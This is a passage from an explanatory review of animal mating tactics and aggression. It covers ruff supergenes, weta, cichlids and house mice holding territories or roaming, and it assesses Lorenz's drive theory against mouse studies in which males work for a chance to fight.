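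Sneaking gives weaker males access to better mates. Young guards are mostly limited to young females, which are less fertile, whereas young sneakers pursue the oldest females as often as the youngest. This may partly make up for sneakers' lower chance of fathering a litter. Each tactic also works better when fewer rivals use it. In the model, when three males are around one female, a male that is the only one using his tactic has a 0.48 chance of fathering her young, while two males that share a tactic have a 0.26 chance each.

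All the mongoose results are correlations, though the long-term records show the same males changing tactic as their status changes. Weight, age and experience tend to increase together, so the records cannot show which of them a male responds to. Temporarily removing the strongest guards would be a more direct test, because the remaining males would immediately rise in status without growing larger or older.

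## Ruffs and other species in which genes fix the tactic

A male ruff keeps one mating role for life, unlike a male banded mongoose, which may guard at one breeding event and sneak at the next. Ruffs are wading birds of northern Eurasia. The males gather on display grounds called leks, where females come to mate. Independents, the most common males, usually have dark plumage and fight for small courts on the lek. Satellites have pale plumage and share an independent's court instead of fighting for their own. Faeders, the smallest males, look like females and mate by stealth. Lank, Farrell and colleagues report in *A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female ruffs* that faeders make up only 0.5–1.5% of males.

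A satellite gains access to a court by submitting to the court's owner. Widemo (1998), in *Alternative reproductive strategies in the ruff, Philomachus pugnax*, describes how the satellite squats in front of the owner, who rests his bill on its head and sometimes pecks it. If a neighbour distracts the owner while a female is ready to mate, the satellite may mate with her in less than a second. The owner may benefit too. On the Swedish island of Gotland, females visited shared courts more often than expected by chance, and successful owners mated at a higher rate when a satellite was beside them. But satellites also follow females around the lek, so this correlation overstates how many females they attract.

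### From breeding records to an inverted chromosome

The breeding evidence came from Lank, Smith, Hanotte and colleagues (1995), in *Genetic polymorphism for alternative mating behaviour in lekking male ruff Philomachus pugnax*. *Genetic mapping of the female mimic morph locus in the ruff* explains that the inheritance of the independent and satellite types fits a single gene with two variants. The satellite variant is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a male a satellite. The gene isn't on a sex chromosome, and females can carry the satellite variant and pass it to their sons. Lank, Farrell and colleagues later showed that a dominant variant also produces faeders, and that females with it are unusually small.

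Under the 1995 model, about 10% of satellites should have had two copies of their variant. Genome studies published in 2016 ruled this out. They traced both satellites and faeders to an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome. One end of the inversion disrupts an essential gene, so birds with two inverted copies do not survive. Every living satellite or faeder therefore has one inverted copy and one normal copy.

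This gives definite predictions for crosses between independents and satellites:

| Father | Mother | Expected sons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No inversion | All independents |
| Satellite | No inversion | Half satellites, half independents |
| Satellite | Carries the satellite inversion | Two thirds satellites, one third independents |

In the last cross, a quarter of the offspring inherit two inverted copies and die, which leaves two satellites for every independent.

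The inversion also helps explain how one inherited difference can affect size, plumage and behaviour together. Paired chromosomes normally exchange segments, but rarely where one copy is inverted. The roughly 100 genes in the inversion therefore pass from parent to offspring almost as a single block. The original inversion is about 3.8 million years old and survives in faeders. The satellite version arose much later, after a rare exchange with the normal chromosome.

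### Testosterone in the blood and in the testes

Independents have high levels of testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have low levels. The pattern is reversed for androstenedione, a weaker hormone that the body can make from testosterone. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, looked for the cause by measuring gene activity in the brains, glands, livers and testes of breeding males.

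Their best candidate was HSD17B2, a gene within the inversion. It encodes an enzyme that converts testosterone to androstenedione. In several tissues, including a brain region that helps control hormone levels, the gene was more active in satellites and faeders than in independents. Most of this activity came from the inverted copy, which also encodes a faster enzyme. In laboratory tests at low testosterone concentrations, the faeder version worked more than three times as fast as the independent version, with the satellite version in between.

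Loveland and colleagues found seven to eight times as much testosterone in the testes of satellites and faeders as in those of independents, although they had expected to find little. The gene's activity in the testes did not differ between the morphs. In blood from nine more males, however, the gene was highly active in satellites and faeders and almost inactive in independents. Satellites and faeders thus seem to keep plenty of testosterone in the testes, where sperm production requires it, and to break it down quickly in the blood.

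These results link the gene to hormone levels, but the link to fighting is less certain. Loveland and colleagues suggest only that the hormone difference may underlie the difference in aggression. The inversion contains many other genes, and the enzyme also acts on other hormones. A direct test would be to raise testosterone in the blood of adult satellites and see whether they begin to fight for courts.

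### Do satellites mate often enough?

If satellites consistently left fewer descendants than independents, their version of the inversion would disappear. Widemo compared each type's share of males with its share of 534 copulations between 1990 and 1992. "Residents" are independents with courts and "marginals" are independents without them. The last column is the share of copulations divided by the share of males, so the average male scores 1.

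| Type | Share of males | Share of copulations | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 29.0% | 88.6% | 3.06 |
| Marginals | 51.9% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| All independents | 80.9% | 90.2% | 1.11 |
| Satellites | 19.1% | 9.9% | 0.52 |

Satellites seem to be only a sixth as successful as residents, but they are nearly half as successful as independents overall. This again shows why researchers need to count unsuccessful males.

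Widemo thought that other advantages could make up the remaining difference. Satellites may mate away from the lek, start breeding younger or live longer, since they don't have to defend a court for weeks with little chance to feed. They also mate less often and may release more sperm each time. These suggestions are reasonable, but he did not measure how such advantages affect lifetime success. An unpublished Finnish study that he cites found no shortfall in satellites' copulations.

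The morphs can stay at stable frequencies without equal success among males, because females carry the inversion too. In captivity, faeder females reproduce less successfully than other females, so faeder males have to compensate by fertilising more eggs or surviving better. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* calculates how many eggs each type of male must fertilise to keep the morphs at stable frequencies if all survive equally well. Relative to an average of 1, an independent needs 0.94, a satellite 1.20 and a faeder 2.94. The calculation also allows for the deaths of offspring with two inverted copies. Nobody has confirmed that wild males achieve these figures, but they show that a male morph could have above-average mating success without becoming more common.

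### Isopods and tree weta

*Paracerceis sculpta*, an isopod from the Gulf of California, is the marine crustacean among Gross's candidates for genetic strategies. Large α males defend harems inside sponges, smaller β males mimic females, and tiny γ males slip into large harems. Shuster and Wade (1991), in *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod*, describe the three types as genetically distinct. They found that the types had equal average reproductive success in monthly samples over two years. Shuster reports that leaving unmated males out of the data makes α males look more successful than they are.

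Male types that are equally successful as adults each month might not be equally successful over a lifetime. The γ males mature fastest but have the shortest adult lives, as Kelly (2024) notes in *Alternative mating strategies in the Wellington tree weta*. If a γ male lived half as long as an α male after maturing, equal monthly success would give him half as many offspring. The types could still be equally fit if γ juveniles were twice as likely to survive to maturity. As with jack salmon, determining whether they are equally fit requires a count that starts with juveniles.

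Kelly's own study concerns tree weta, large flightless insects from New Zealand. Males use their jaws to fight for tree cavities that shelter females. The largest males control the largest groups of females, small males sneak or search for unguarded females, and intermediate males can fight or sneak. Kelly hatched the eggs of wild females in a laboratory and raised each juvenile alone under the same conditions.

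Of 63 males, nine matured at the eighth juvenile stage, 27 at the ninth and 27 at the tenth. Their heads, which indicate jaw size, averaged 17.8, 21.4 and 25.4 mm respectively. All the females matured at the tenth stage. Kelly concluded that the males differ genetically, because three types appeared without any difference in food, temperature or company.

Alternatively, all males may carry the same genes and develop into one of the three types at random, which would be a mixed strategy in Gross's terms. Kelly cites field evidence that the types have equal fitness and stable proportions, but a mixed strategy also predicts both. The experiment used only one diet, so it could not show how males would develop on another. Kelly did not record which eggs came from which mother and acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish one gene from many. Raising brothers from known parents on rich and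 poor diets would be a much stronger test.

### Why resemblance between fathers and sons is not enough

As Gross pointed out for dung beetles, sons may resemble their fathers because they inherit body size rather than the tactic. Suppose 70% of horned fathers' sons grow large enough for horns, compared with 40% of hornless fathers' sons. If poor food kept every larva small, the sons of both kinds of father would all be hornless.

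Ruff sons also don't always share their father's tactic. If a fifth of females carried the satellite inversion and faeders were absent, 10% of independents' sons would be satellites, compared with about 53% of satellites' sons. The evidence that the ruff's tactic is fixed while the beetle's depends on food comes not from these percentages alone but from the ratios of tactics among offspring of birds with known genotypes, and from whether those ratios stay the same when conditions change.

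*Lamprologus callipterus*, a cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, provides a good test of inheritance. Large nest males collect empty snail shells, in which females lay eggs. Dwarf males are small enough to enter a shell beside a spawning female. In *Paternal inheritance of growth in fish pursuing alternative reproductive tactics* (2013), Wirtz-Ocaňa, Schütz and colleagues raised 21 broods under standard conditions. Seven of the mothers had one brood with each kind of male, which helped separate the father's influence from the mother's.

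At 12 months, sons of nest males averaged 43 mm and sons of dwarf males 28 mm. Daughters averaged between 34 and 35 mm whichever kind of father they had. The inherited difference therefore seems to affect growth only in males, since genes that reduced size in both sexes should have made the daughters of dwarf males small too.

Wirtz-Ocaňa and colleagues also varied food, temperature and the number of shells, and no combination produced dwarf males. This part of the evidence is weaker because many of the fish died and all had the same father, a nest male. Sons of dwarf males might have responded differently. It matters to test both inheritance and the environment because both can influence the tactic. In Chinook salmon, a male's tendency to become a jack is heritable, but rearing conditions also affect how many males become jacks.

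The main predictions are:

| Test | Genetically fixed tactics | Conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross males and females of known ancestry | Mendelian ratios if one gene is responsible | No fixed ratios, though families may differ in size or switchpoint |
| Change food or rivals during development | Each genotype keeps its tactic | More males take up the tactic that suits the new conditions |
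| Make one tactic more common | Its fitness should fall | Its fitness may fall |

Experiments that change the animals' food or rivals separate the two explanations most clearly, provided they change the cue the animals use and do so early enough. Researchers must also check survival, because a harsh diet could alter the ratio of male types by killing more males of one type.

Conditional tactics can also lose fitness as they become more common, so such a decline is poor evidence that genes fix a tactic. It is more useful for explaining how genetic types persist. Satellite ruffs need courts to share, and all 20 satellite copulations that Widemo saw in 1994 and 1995 involved males already paired with a court owner. Satellites should therefore do worse if they become too common, but this is an inference from their behaviour rather than a measurement.

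Simple genetic control of tactics may be rare because selection tends to make it more complicated. Shuster, drawing on Montgomery Slatkin's theoretical work, argues that frequency-dependent selection favours additional genes that bring the fitness of different types closer together. A tactic first controlled by one gene may then come to depend on many. The ruff's inversion may have slowed this process by keeping many genes together, but this is speculative.

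### Fighters and non-fighters without a choice

Some male ruffs fight for courts and others do not, but no male chooses between these roles. Marginals, the independents without courts, show how this differs from a conditional strategy. They were about half of the males but obtained only 1.6% of copulations, and satellites did roughly 17 times better per male. A marginal might gain a great deal in that season if it could become a satellite, but Widemo knew of only one recorded switch between the two types, and it was temporary. Being an independent can still be worthwhile over a lifetime, because some marginals later win courts.

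In these species, genes limit which tactics a male can use, but he still responds to his circumstances within those limits. An independent ruff can gain or lose a court, and satellites paired with court owners for 42% of their time on the lek when females were present, compared with 15% when females were absent. Nest-male cichlids sometimes sneak.

The proportion of fighters can also change even if no individual changes tactic. If holding a court became less rewarding, males following a conditional rule could stop fighting within a season. Independent ruffs could give up their courts, but they would not become satellites, so satellites would become more common only if they left more surviving descendants than independents over the following generations.

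## House mice: one genotype, two tactics

A male ruff's role depends on which version of a chromosome he inherits. In some strains of laboratory mice, long inbreeding has made the males almost genetically identical. If these males still divide into fighters and non-fighters, the cause must be their circumstances, their histories or chance.

Male house mice compete for places with food and shelter, where females nest. Territorial males are fighters and attack other males that enter their areas. Males without territories roam through these areas and may mate there by stealth, much like sneakers.

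### Eight early males and twelve latecomers

*Genetically identical mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions* (Zipple, Vogt and Sheehan, 2024) describes a study of C57BL/6J mice, a common inbred laboratory strain. The mice lived in a 15 by 38 m outdoor enclosure with 12 plastic tubs. Each tub held food and shelter and had a single entrance pipe, which a male could defend. An antenna under each entrance recorded the mice's electronic tags.

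The researchers first released eight males and eight females. By the fifth night, four males held one tub each and four held two, so no tub was free. Of all male records at the tubs, 99.97% came from the tub's holder. On the sixth night, the researchers added 12 more males and 12 more females of the same strain and age.

The residents' response depended on how much they had to defend. The table gives the average number of trips between tubs per night.

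| Residents | Nights 1–5 | Night 6 | Nights 7–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males with two tubs | 11.0 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| Males with one tub | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Males with two tubs nearly quadrupled their patrols but still kept intruders out less well than males with one. In the week after the newcomers arrived, males with one tub accounted for 98% of the male records there. Males with two accounted for 95% at one tub but only 77% at the other. Because the same males changed their behaviour overnight, the records are good evidence that residents adjust to their social surroundings. But new females arrived on the same night, and the males may have been responding partly to them.

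No newcomer took over a tub during the next two weeks. Twice a newcomer briefly became the most frequent male at a tub, but the holder soon regained it. The newcomers and the original males had visited similar numbers of tubs after three nights in the enclosure, but over the next 12 nights the surviving newcomers entered an average of 4.2 new tubs and the original males 0.6. Newcomers often returned to a tub they had visited the night before, especially if its holder had two tubs to defend.

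Over the full 35 days, males without territories died at 5.9 times the rate of territorial males. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few males, and the plausible range is 1.2 to 29.1. Territorial males also spent much more time in the tubs with females. Holding a second tub did not increase a male's time with females, and Zipple and colleagues suspect that males keep it in case they lose the first. They thought it very likely that territorial males had more offspring, but did not test paternity.

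Random choice of tactic cannot explain the split. If eight of the 20 males had become territorial at random, the chance that they were exactly the eight early arrivals would be about 1 in 126,000. The males' circumstances must have mattered, but the experiment cannot show which ones, because it used a single enclosure and arrival order, prior residence and crowding all changed together. The early males had five nights to learn the ground and settle in before the others arrived, and the newcomers entered a more crowded population.

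The antennas also did not record attacks. The newcomers may have avoided fights they were likely to lose, as a conditional strategy predicts, or they may have fought as hard as the residents and lost. If some residents were removed and the roamers then claimed the empty tubs, their roaming must have depended on the residents' presence. Video of encounters before the removal could show whether the roamers had been holding back.

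### Winning at home

A male can become a roamer without arriving late. Vogt, Zipple and colleagues (2024), in *Female behavior drives the formation of distinct social structures*, released ten males and ten females together into enclosures with eight tubs. They ran four ten-day trials with C57BL/6J mice and three with descendants of wild mice. In both kinds of mouse, some males took over tubs while others roamed. By the third day, a single male accounted for an average of 93% of the male records at a tub.

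The seven trials also show how much location matters. When two males met in a tub, Vogt and colleagues counted the one that left first as the loser. The 32 territorial males recorded both in their own tubs and in other males' tubs won 82% of their encounters at home but only 18% away, and 19 of them lost every away encounter. If strength alone decided the outcome, the same male should have done about equally well in both places. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because a male becomes a tub's holder by outstaying other males there. Of the 69 away wins, 50 came on the first day, before ownership had settled.

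In the hawk-dove game, the rule "fight if resident, retreat if intruder" can be stable for the same reason as "fight if larger, retreat if smaller". With the earlier values of V and C and equally strong rivals, males that follow the residency rule get an average payoff of 1 if they are residents in half of their encounters. A hawk among them would average 0, and a dove would average 0.5.

The 12 latecomers, however, were intruders at every tub. Grafen's objection to conventions that always make the same animal the loser applies to them, since a male with no home gains nothing from a rule that protects residents. Respect for ownership alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of takeovers. The residents may have had a real advantage on familiar ground, or roaming males may have mated often enough that a dangerous fight wasn't worth the risk.

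Genotype still affects how readily males divide into winners and losers. Battivelli, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Induction of territorial dominance and subordination behaviors in laboratory mice*, housed two unfamiliar males in adjoining compartments for two days and then opened the barrier for two hours. In pairs from CD1, a genetically varied laboratory strain, the males began on equal terms, but one came to do most of the attacking and chasing while the other fled and hid. Every CD1 pair fought. Only 11 of 18 C57BL/6 pairs did, and those 11 formed no stable hierarchy.

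This seems to conflict with the territories that C57BL/6J males established outdoors, but two hours may have been too short. In the trials by Vogt and colleagues, C57BL/6J males separated much more slowly than the descendants of wild mice. The wild-descended males had spent half of their total time together within about 54 minutes, compared with 590 minutes for C57BL/6J males. Other strains and wild populations may therefore not all divide as C57BL/6J does.

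### How early luck can accumulate

When genetically identical males arrive together, neither genes nor arrival order can determine which of them gets a territory. In *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency*, Zipple, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied the development of nearly identical mice living outdoors. Among males, which competed intensely for resources, small chance differences early in life grew into large and lasting ones. This process appeared to be absent in females, which did not compete intensely.

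A 2025 WHCP radio report on the study gives the example of a male that happens to win a fight over food with a genetically identical rival. The extra food helps him grow larger, so he is more likely to win the next fight.

Even a simple version of this feedback has a large effect. Suppose two equally able males meet five times. If each male has a 50% chance of winning every contest, one of them will win all five only 6% of the time. If the winner of each contest has an 80% chance of winning the next, one of them will win all five 41% of the time. An observer might wrongly conclude that the unbeaten male was born a better fighter.

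An abstract of an earlier version, *Sex-specific competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency*, suggests that competition among males may limit its own evolutionary effect. Strong competition should make some males far more successful than others, which would normally give selection more to act on. But if success depends largely on early luck, the winners have few advantageous genes to pass on.

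Comparing the sexes gives weaker evidence about competition than an experiment would, because males and females differ in many other ways. A better test would vary competition among males alone, for instance by giving some groups more defensible places than they could use. If competition magnifies early luck, males in those groups should stay more alike than males in other groups.

Early life can also influence a male's competitiveness before his first adult fight. *Communal breeding affects offspring behaviours associated with a competitive social environment* reports that male house mice raised in communal nests were more competitive towards unrelated opponents as adults than males raised in single nests. They were also more willing to cross a water barrier to reach a new territory, though they were no more active in general.

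Luck of this kind is compatible with a conditional strategy. Two males could follow the same rule and end up with different tactics because chance made one of them larger. But luck complicates the idea of status. A male beetle's status depends largely on how much he ate as a larva, whereas a male mouse's depends partly on earlier contests, so losing a fight can both cause low status and result from it.

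### Males that switch

Outside inbred strains, males differ genetically as well as by chance. Darmis, Vezyrakis and Guenther (2025), in *Male reproductive tactics in house mice*, followed 244 males descended from wild mice caught in western Germany. The mice lived in four enclosures of about 20 m², each with 12 nest boxes. Every four to five weeks, the researchers caught all the mice and classed a male as territorial if he was the only adult male in a nest box and as a roamer if he was outside the boxes. In two other populations, they used antennas to confirm that territorial males spent far more time in the boxes than roamers.

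Of the 199 males with at least two usable records, 129 switched tactic at least once. Another 61 were always recorded as roamers, and nine always as territorial. The study had only about three monthly records per male, so many of these 70 males might have switched if observed for longer. The study's statistical model estimated that a male held a territory for about 20 days at a stretch and roamed for about 65.

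Body mass was the clearest predictor of a male's tactic. Territorial males weighed 30.5 g on average and roamers 28.9 g, and a roamer was about 20% more likely to become territorial for each extra gram. Roaming was also more common in large populations and when there were many males for each sexually active female. Among males of the same mass, older ones were more likely to roam. Status thus seems to influence the tactic, as in the banded mongooses, but these are correlations, and a male might also gain weight because he holds a territory.

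Darmis and colleagues also measured repeatability, the share of the variation in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

repeatability = variance between males / (variance between males + variance within males).

The estimated repeatability was 0.18, on a scale where 0 would mean that males did not differ consistently and 1 that no male ever changed tactic. As a rough illustration, suppose that males are territorial 27% of the time, about the share the model implies, and treat repeatability as the correlation between a male's tactics in two different months. A male that is territorial in one month then has a 40% chance of being territorial in another, compared with 22% for a roamer. A male's past tactic therefore predicts his later tactic only weakly.

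Some nest boxes were empty at every check. Either some territorial males controlled more than one box, as happened in the outdoor enclosure, or some roamers left vacant boxes unclaimed. If roamers left boxes unclaimed, a shortage of boxes does not fully explain roaming, and a small male may have done better by avoiding the work and danger of defending a box.

### Do territorial males have more offspring?

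Darmis and colleagues concluded that the two tactics have equal average fitness, but territorial males appeared to have a large advantage in the outdoor experiment. The conditions and methods differed in several ways.

| | Zipple and colleagues, 2024 | Darmis and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 20 from one inbred strain | 244 descended from wild mice |
| Mice per m² when stocked | 0.07 | 2 |
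| Location of food | Inside the defended tubs | At nine stations across the enclosure |
| Longest observation | 35 days | 11 months |
| Measure of reproduction | Time with females | Offspring identified by genetic tests |
| Males with the higher death rate | Those without territories | Territorial males, under average conditions |

The location of the food may explain why the studies found opposite results for survival. Outdoors, a male without a tub had to enter a rival's territory to reach the food provided. In the German enclosures, a roaming male could eat at any station, while territorial males still had to defend their boxes. Roamers there died at a much higher rate when males were numerous relative to sexually active females, so their survival advantage also depended on competition. Moving the food out of the tubs in an outdoor enclosure would test this explanation.

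The difference in reproduction is smaller than the two conclusions imply. Darmis and colleagues had complete records for 104 males and found that those that roamed more often were less likely ever to breed. Of the 61 that always roamed, 22 had offspring (36%), compared with roughly 70% of the others. Among the males that bred, the number of offspring did not depend on how often they roamed.

That second result does not establish equal fitness. If roamers are less likely to breed, and those that do have no more offspring than territorial males, the average roamer must have fewer. Across all 244 males, including those that never bred, males that were always territorial averaged 2.47 offspring, roamers 1.91 and switchers 2.45. The differences were not statistically significant, but only 19 males were always territorial. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations, the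 data are consistent with territorial males doing as well as roamers or having about two more offspring.

Both projects therefore leave room for a moderate advantage to territorial males. A conditional strategy does not require equal averages in any case.

### Who fathers the litters

The outdoor experiment could not show whether roamers father young. Darmis and Guenther (2026), in *Polyandry is shaped by male mating behavior in house mice*, used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 329 litters from the German enclosures. About a third of the litters had more than one father.

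| Fathers' tactics around conception | Litters with one father | Litters with several fathers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one roamer | 122 | 94 |
| Territorial males only | 94 | 10 |
| All litters with known tactics | 216 | 104 |

Roamers fathered 56% of the litters with one father and were among the fathers of 90% of those with several. Much of this gap arises because a litter with two fathers has two chances to include a roamer. If each father had a 56% chance of being a roamer, at least one of the two would be a roamer about 81% of the time.

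Litters were also more likely to have several fathers when more roamers were present around conception, while the number of territorial males made no detectable difference. Darmis and Guenther see this as a sign that roamers mate by stealth. But enclosures with more roamers also had more adult males, so the cause could be the number of rivals rather than their tactic.

In litters with more than one father, territorial males each fathered about a third more pups than roamers did. The two tactics produced similar numbers of pups in litters with a single father. Food quality made no clear difference to how the tactics compared.

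Roamers fathered more than half of the single-father litters, which is surprising because a sneaker that mates alongside a territorial male should usually share the litter with him. The definitions may partly explain this. In the 2025 study, the researchers left out months in which several adult males shared a nest box. In the 2026 study, they counted the heaviest male in a box as territorial and all other adult males as roamers. Some of these roamers may therefore have lived in a box with regular access to its females. Darmis and Guenther also reported that roamers were the main "contributors", meaning males that fathered a smaller share of a litter. But they allowed only territorial males to count as a litter's main father, so this result partly follows from their method.

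The paternity data do not show that the average roamer does as well as the average territorial male. Roamers accounted for 59% of the cases in which a male of known tactic fathered young in a litter. If 73% of adult males were roamers, as the earlier study's estimates suggest, the average roamer would have fathered young in about half as many litters as the average territorial male. This comparison is rough because the definition changed, and an exact one would require counting the males that fathered no young.

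### Consistent differences without different genes

The experiments on inbred mice give strong evidence that one genotype can produce both territorial males and roamers. In the German records, most males observed several times changed tactic, so the roles are not fixed for life as they are in the ruff. Milewski et al. (2025), who studied how male CD-1 mice respond to changes in social status, describe such changes as rapid. The evidence that males follow a conditional rule is good but less direct, because a male that chose to roam would usually be hard to tell from one that tried to hold a territory and failed.

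Darmis and colleagues interpret the repeatability of 0.18 as a "personality component" of the tactics, but it could arise even if all males follow the same rule. Their calculation allowed for age but not for body mass, and a male that is heavy in one month will usually be heavy in the next. Two males with the same switchpoint would then differ consistently in tactic because they differed consistently in mass. Males that hold a nest box may also stick to the same tactic because a box is easier to keep than to win.

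Even genetically identical males differ consistently in their behaviour. For the newcomers in the outdoor enclosure, Zipple and colleagues estimated that a male's identity accounted for 25% of the variation in how many tubs he visited each night. Genetic differences cannot explain this, but early luck might. The 25% is not comparable with the 0.18, which concerns a different behaviour over a much longer period.

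Some of the consistency in the German population could still be genetic, since males may inherit different switchpoints, as salmon seem to. To find out, researchers could compare brothers with unrelated males of the same mass, or place males from several inbred strains in one enclosure. If males of some strains held territories at a lower mass than others, their switchpoints would differ genetically. If strain made no difference among males of the same mass, mice would fit Gross's original assumption of a single shared rule more closely than salmon do.

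## Whether aggression is a drive or a conditional policy

In the enclosure studies, a male mouse held a territory or roamed depending on his weight, his rivals and his history. Those results fit a conditional policy, but they don't show what makes a male attack. He might fight only for what a win usually brings, or he might also find fighting rewarding in itself.

### Lorenz's theory

Konrad Lorenz regarded aggression as a universal primary drive, according to the psychiatrist Eliot Slater's review of *On Aggression*. By aggression, Lorenz mainly meant fighting within a species. In his view, a predator that kills prey is not in an aggressive mood, and animals of different species can mostly live side by side in peace.

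In the drive theory of aggression, an energy specific to fighting builds up while an animal does not fight. This lowers the threshold for attack, so a weaker stimulus can start a fight. Fighting discharges the energy and raises the threshold again. Lorenz had earlier compared instincts in general to a tank that slowly fills with liquid. The pressure inside and the pull of an outside stimulus together open a valve, so a very full tank needs hardly any stimulus.

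If aggression is a drive, an animal kept from fighting should become easier to provoke. It should go looking for opponents, and eventually attack unsuitable targets or make fighting movements with no opponent present. After a fight it should be calmer. Lorenz's best-known example came from cichlid fish in aquariums, where a male with no neighbours to fight may attack his own mate.

The zoologist Robert Hinde criticised energy models of behaviour in 1960, three years before Lorenz's book appeared in German. He warned that biologists could easily mistake the metaphor of "energy" for something real in the nervous system. He also objected to the idea that behaviour stops because the energy behind it has run out. Many activities end when the animal meets a particular stimulus, however little effort it has spent. A fight, for instance, may end because the rival has left.

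Lorenz relied partly on an analogy with feeding and drinking. An animal that goes without food runs short of something its body needs, so it benefits from becoming more ready to eat. Nobody has identified a similar shortage in an animal that goes without fighting.

### Does readiness to fight build up?

Isolated animals often become more aggressive, as Lorenz predicted. But an isolated animal also has no company, hasn't recently lost a fight and is no longer familiar with its neighbours. Animals may get used to others while living in a group and lose this tolerance when alone, which would make them more aggressive without any stored energy.

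Paul Stevenson and Jan Rillich tested some of these explanations in field crickets in 2013. Males that had been kept in groups seldom went beyond threats when paired, while males that had been kept alone usually fought. Males kept in mesh cages among other crickets, where they could touch their neighbours' antennae but not fight, were as aggressive as isolated males, so getting used to company can't explain why grouped males rarely fight.

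The timing of isolation's effects counts against Lorenz, though the mesh cages alone do not, since the males in them had also gone without fighting. Males isolated for six days were no more aggressive than males isolated for one, and grouped males needed only about three hours alone to become as aggressive as lifelong isolates. A defeated cricket also takes about three hours to recover. Stevenson and Rillich concluded that grouped crickets are peaceful because most of them have recently lost fights, and that isolation gives them time to recover.

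Winning makes crickets more aggressive for a while. Mice also become more aggressive when they win a series of fights, as Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) note in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. If fighting discharged stored energy, winners should become less aggressive with each fight, because they fight for as long as the losers do.

In cichlids, the group that supplied Lorenz's example, isolation can reduce aggression rather than increase it as he predicted. Walter Heiligenberg and Ursula Kramer found in 1972 that males became less ready to attack when they went without seeing a rival, and more ready when they regularly saw a dummy one. The evidence for stored aggressive energy is therefore poor. Animals could still have a drive to fight, because fighting could be rewarding even if the reward doesn't grow with time since the last fight.

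### Adding a reward for fighting itself

The earlier rule for a single contest, x > C/(V + C), assumes that fighting has no value apart from its result. Suppose instead that an animal gets an internal reward b whenever it fights, whether it wins or loses. If its rival is certain to fight, it values the contest at

xV − (1 − x)C + b,

and it fights when

x > (C − b)/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 6, a reward of b = 1 lowers the required chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.625. When there is nothing to win (V = 0), an animal with b = 1 still fights if its chance of winning is greater than 5/6, but an animal with b = 0 never gains by fighting.

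| Reward for fighting, b | Required chance of winning when V = 2 | Required chance of winning when V = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Never gains |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Any chance | Any chance |

Animals in the first three rows all avoid opponents that are too strong for them when V is 2. Two of the three have a drive to fight but still follow a conditional policy. Evidence that animals fight weak rivals and retreat from strong ones therefore cannot rule out a drive. A better test is to remove everything a win could bring and see whether the animal still seeks a fight.

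In Lorenz's theory, b would grow between fights. If it grew by 0.5 a day, an animal that needed a 75% chance of winning on the first day would need only 62.5% two days later. After 12 days it would fight any rival it had any chance of beating.

V and C are measured in expected offspring, but b exists only in the animal's valuation. An animal with b = 1 and a 70% chance of winning would fight for a prize of 2, even though such fights would reduce its offspring by 0.4 on average. Selection should therefore reduce b unless it stands in for a real benefit. For example, a fight might discourage later intruders regardless of who wins. If that added one offspring on average, an animal with b = 1 would make the right choices without foreseeing the benefit.

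### Mice that work for a chance to attack

Male mice will work for a fight that brings them no food, water or mate. Researchers put a panel with two holes in the home cage of each of 76 males. If a male poked his nose into one hole, he got 5 to 10 seconds with a submissive male that had lost many earlier fights, while poking the other hole did nothing. Of the males tested, 43 learned to prefer the hole that brought an opponent, and by the last day of training they attacked on 97% of these visits.

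Wanting company can't fully explain the poking, because the males poked less when a perforated enclosure kept them from attacking the visitor. They also poked less when the visitor was a male that had not been repeatedly defeated, and returned to their earlier rate when the submissive male came back.

These results match an animal with b = 1 and V = 0 quite closely. The resident had no need to defend his cage, since the rival appeared only when he poked. An animal with no internal reward would not have poked. One with b = 1 would seek out an opponent it was almost sure to beat and lose interest in one it might not beat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the same animals have both a drive and a conditional policy.

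The reward may come from winning rather than from fighting. If an animal valued winning itself at 1 and fighting itself at 0, it would fight when V = 0 only if its chance of winning exceeded 6/7, or about 0.86. That is too close to 0.83 for the poking experiment to distinguish the two thresholds. Researchers would have to vary how often a male wins without changing how much he fights.

The other 33 males never came to prefer the hole that brought an opponent, although similar males readily learned a comparable task when the reward was water. An appetite for fighting is therefore far from universal, even among male laboratory mice. The males that did develop this preference had been more aggressive towards ordinary intruders beforehand.

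Pressing a lever for access to another mouse doesn't by itself show that a mouse wants to fight. In *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, Lee, Venniro and colleagues (2024) trained male CD1 mice to press for contact with a familiar cagemate. CD1 males will also press for the chance to attack, so an experimenter has to check what they do when the other mouse arrives and whether they keep pressing when they can't attack it.

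In *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice*, Golden, Heins and colleagues (2017) used tests from drug addiction research. They trained older CD1 males to press a lever for access to younger males of another strain. The males went back to seeking fights after a period without them, and after punishment had suppressed the habit. In a large group, about 19% attacked intensely and worked hardest for a fight. These males were also less likely to choose a different reward, and punishment deterred them less.

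This subset is the best evidence for a drive that persists when fighting no longer benefits the animal. Golden and colleagues described these mice as "addicted" and suggested that compulsive aggression may have an evolutionary origin. The comparison with addiction is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that selection favoured it, because animals also press levers for drugs that their ancestors never encountered. The other four fifths of the mice responded more readily to punishment or to an alternative, as expected of a conditional policy with a modest b.

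The habit also seems to use brain circuits that serve reward more generally. Golden, Jin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Nucleus Accumbens Drd1-Expressing Neurons Control Aggression Self-Administration and Aggression Seeking in Mice* that the habit depends on certain dopamine-sensitive neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in the pursuit of many rewards, including food and drugs.

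### Attack by stimulation

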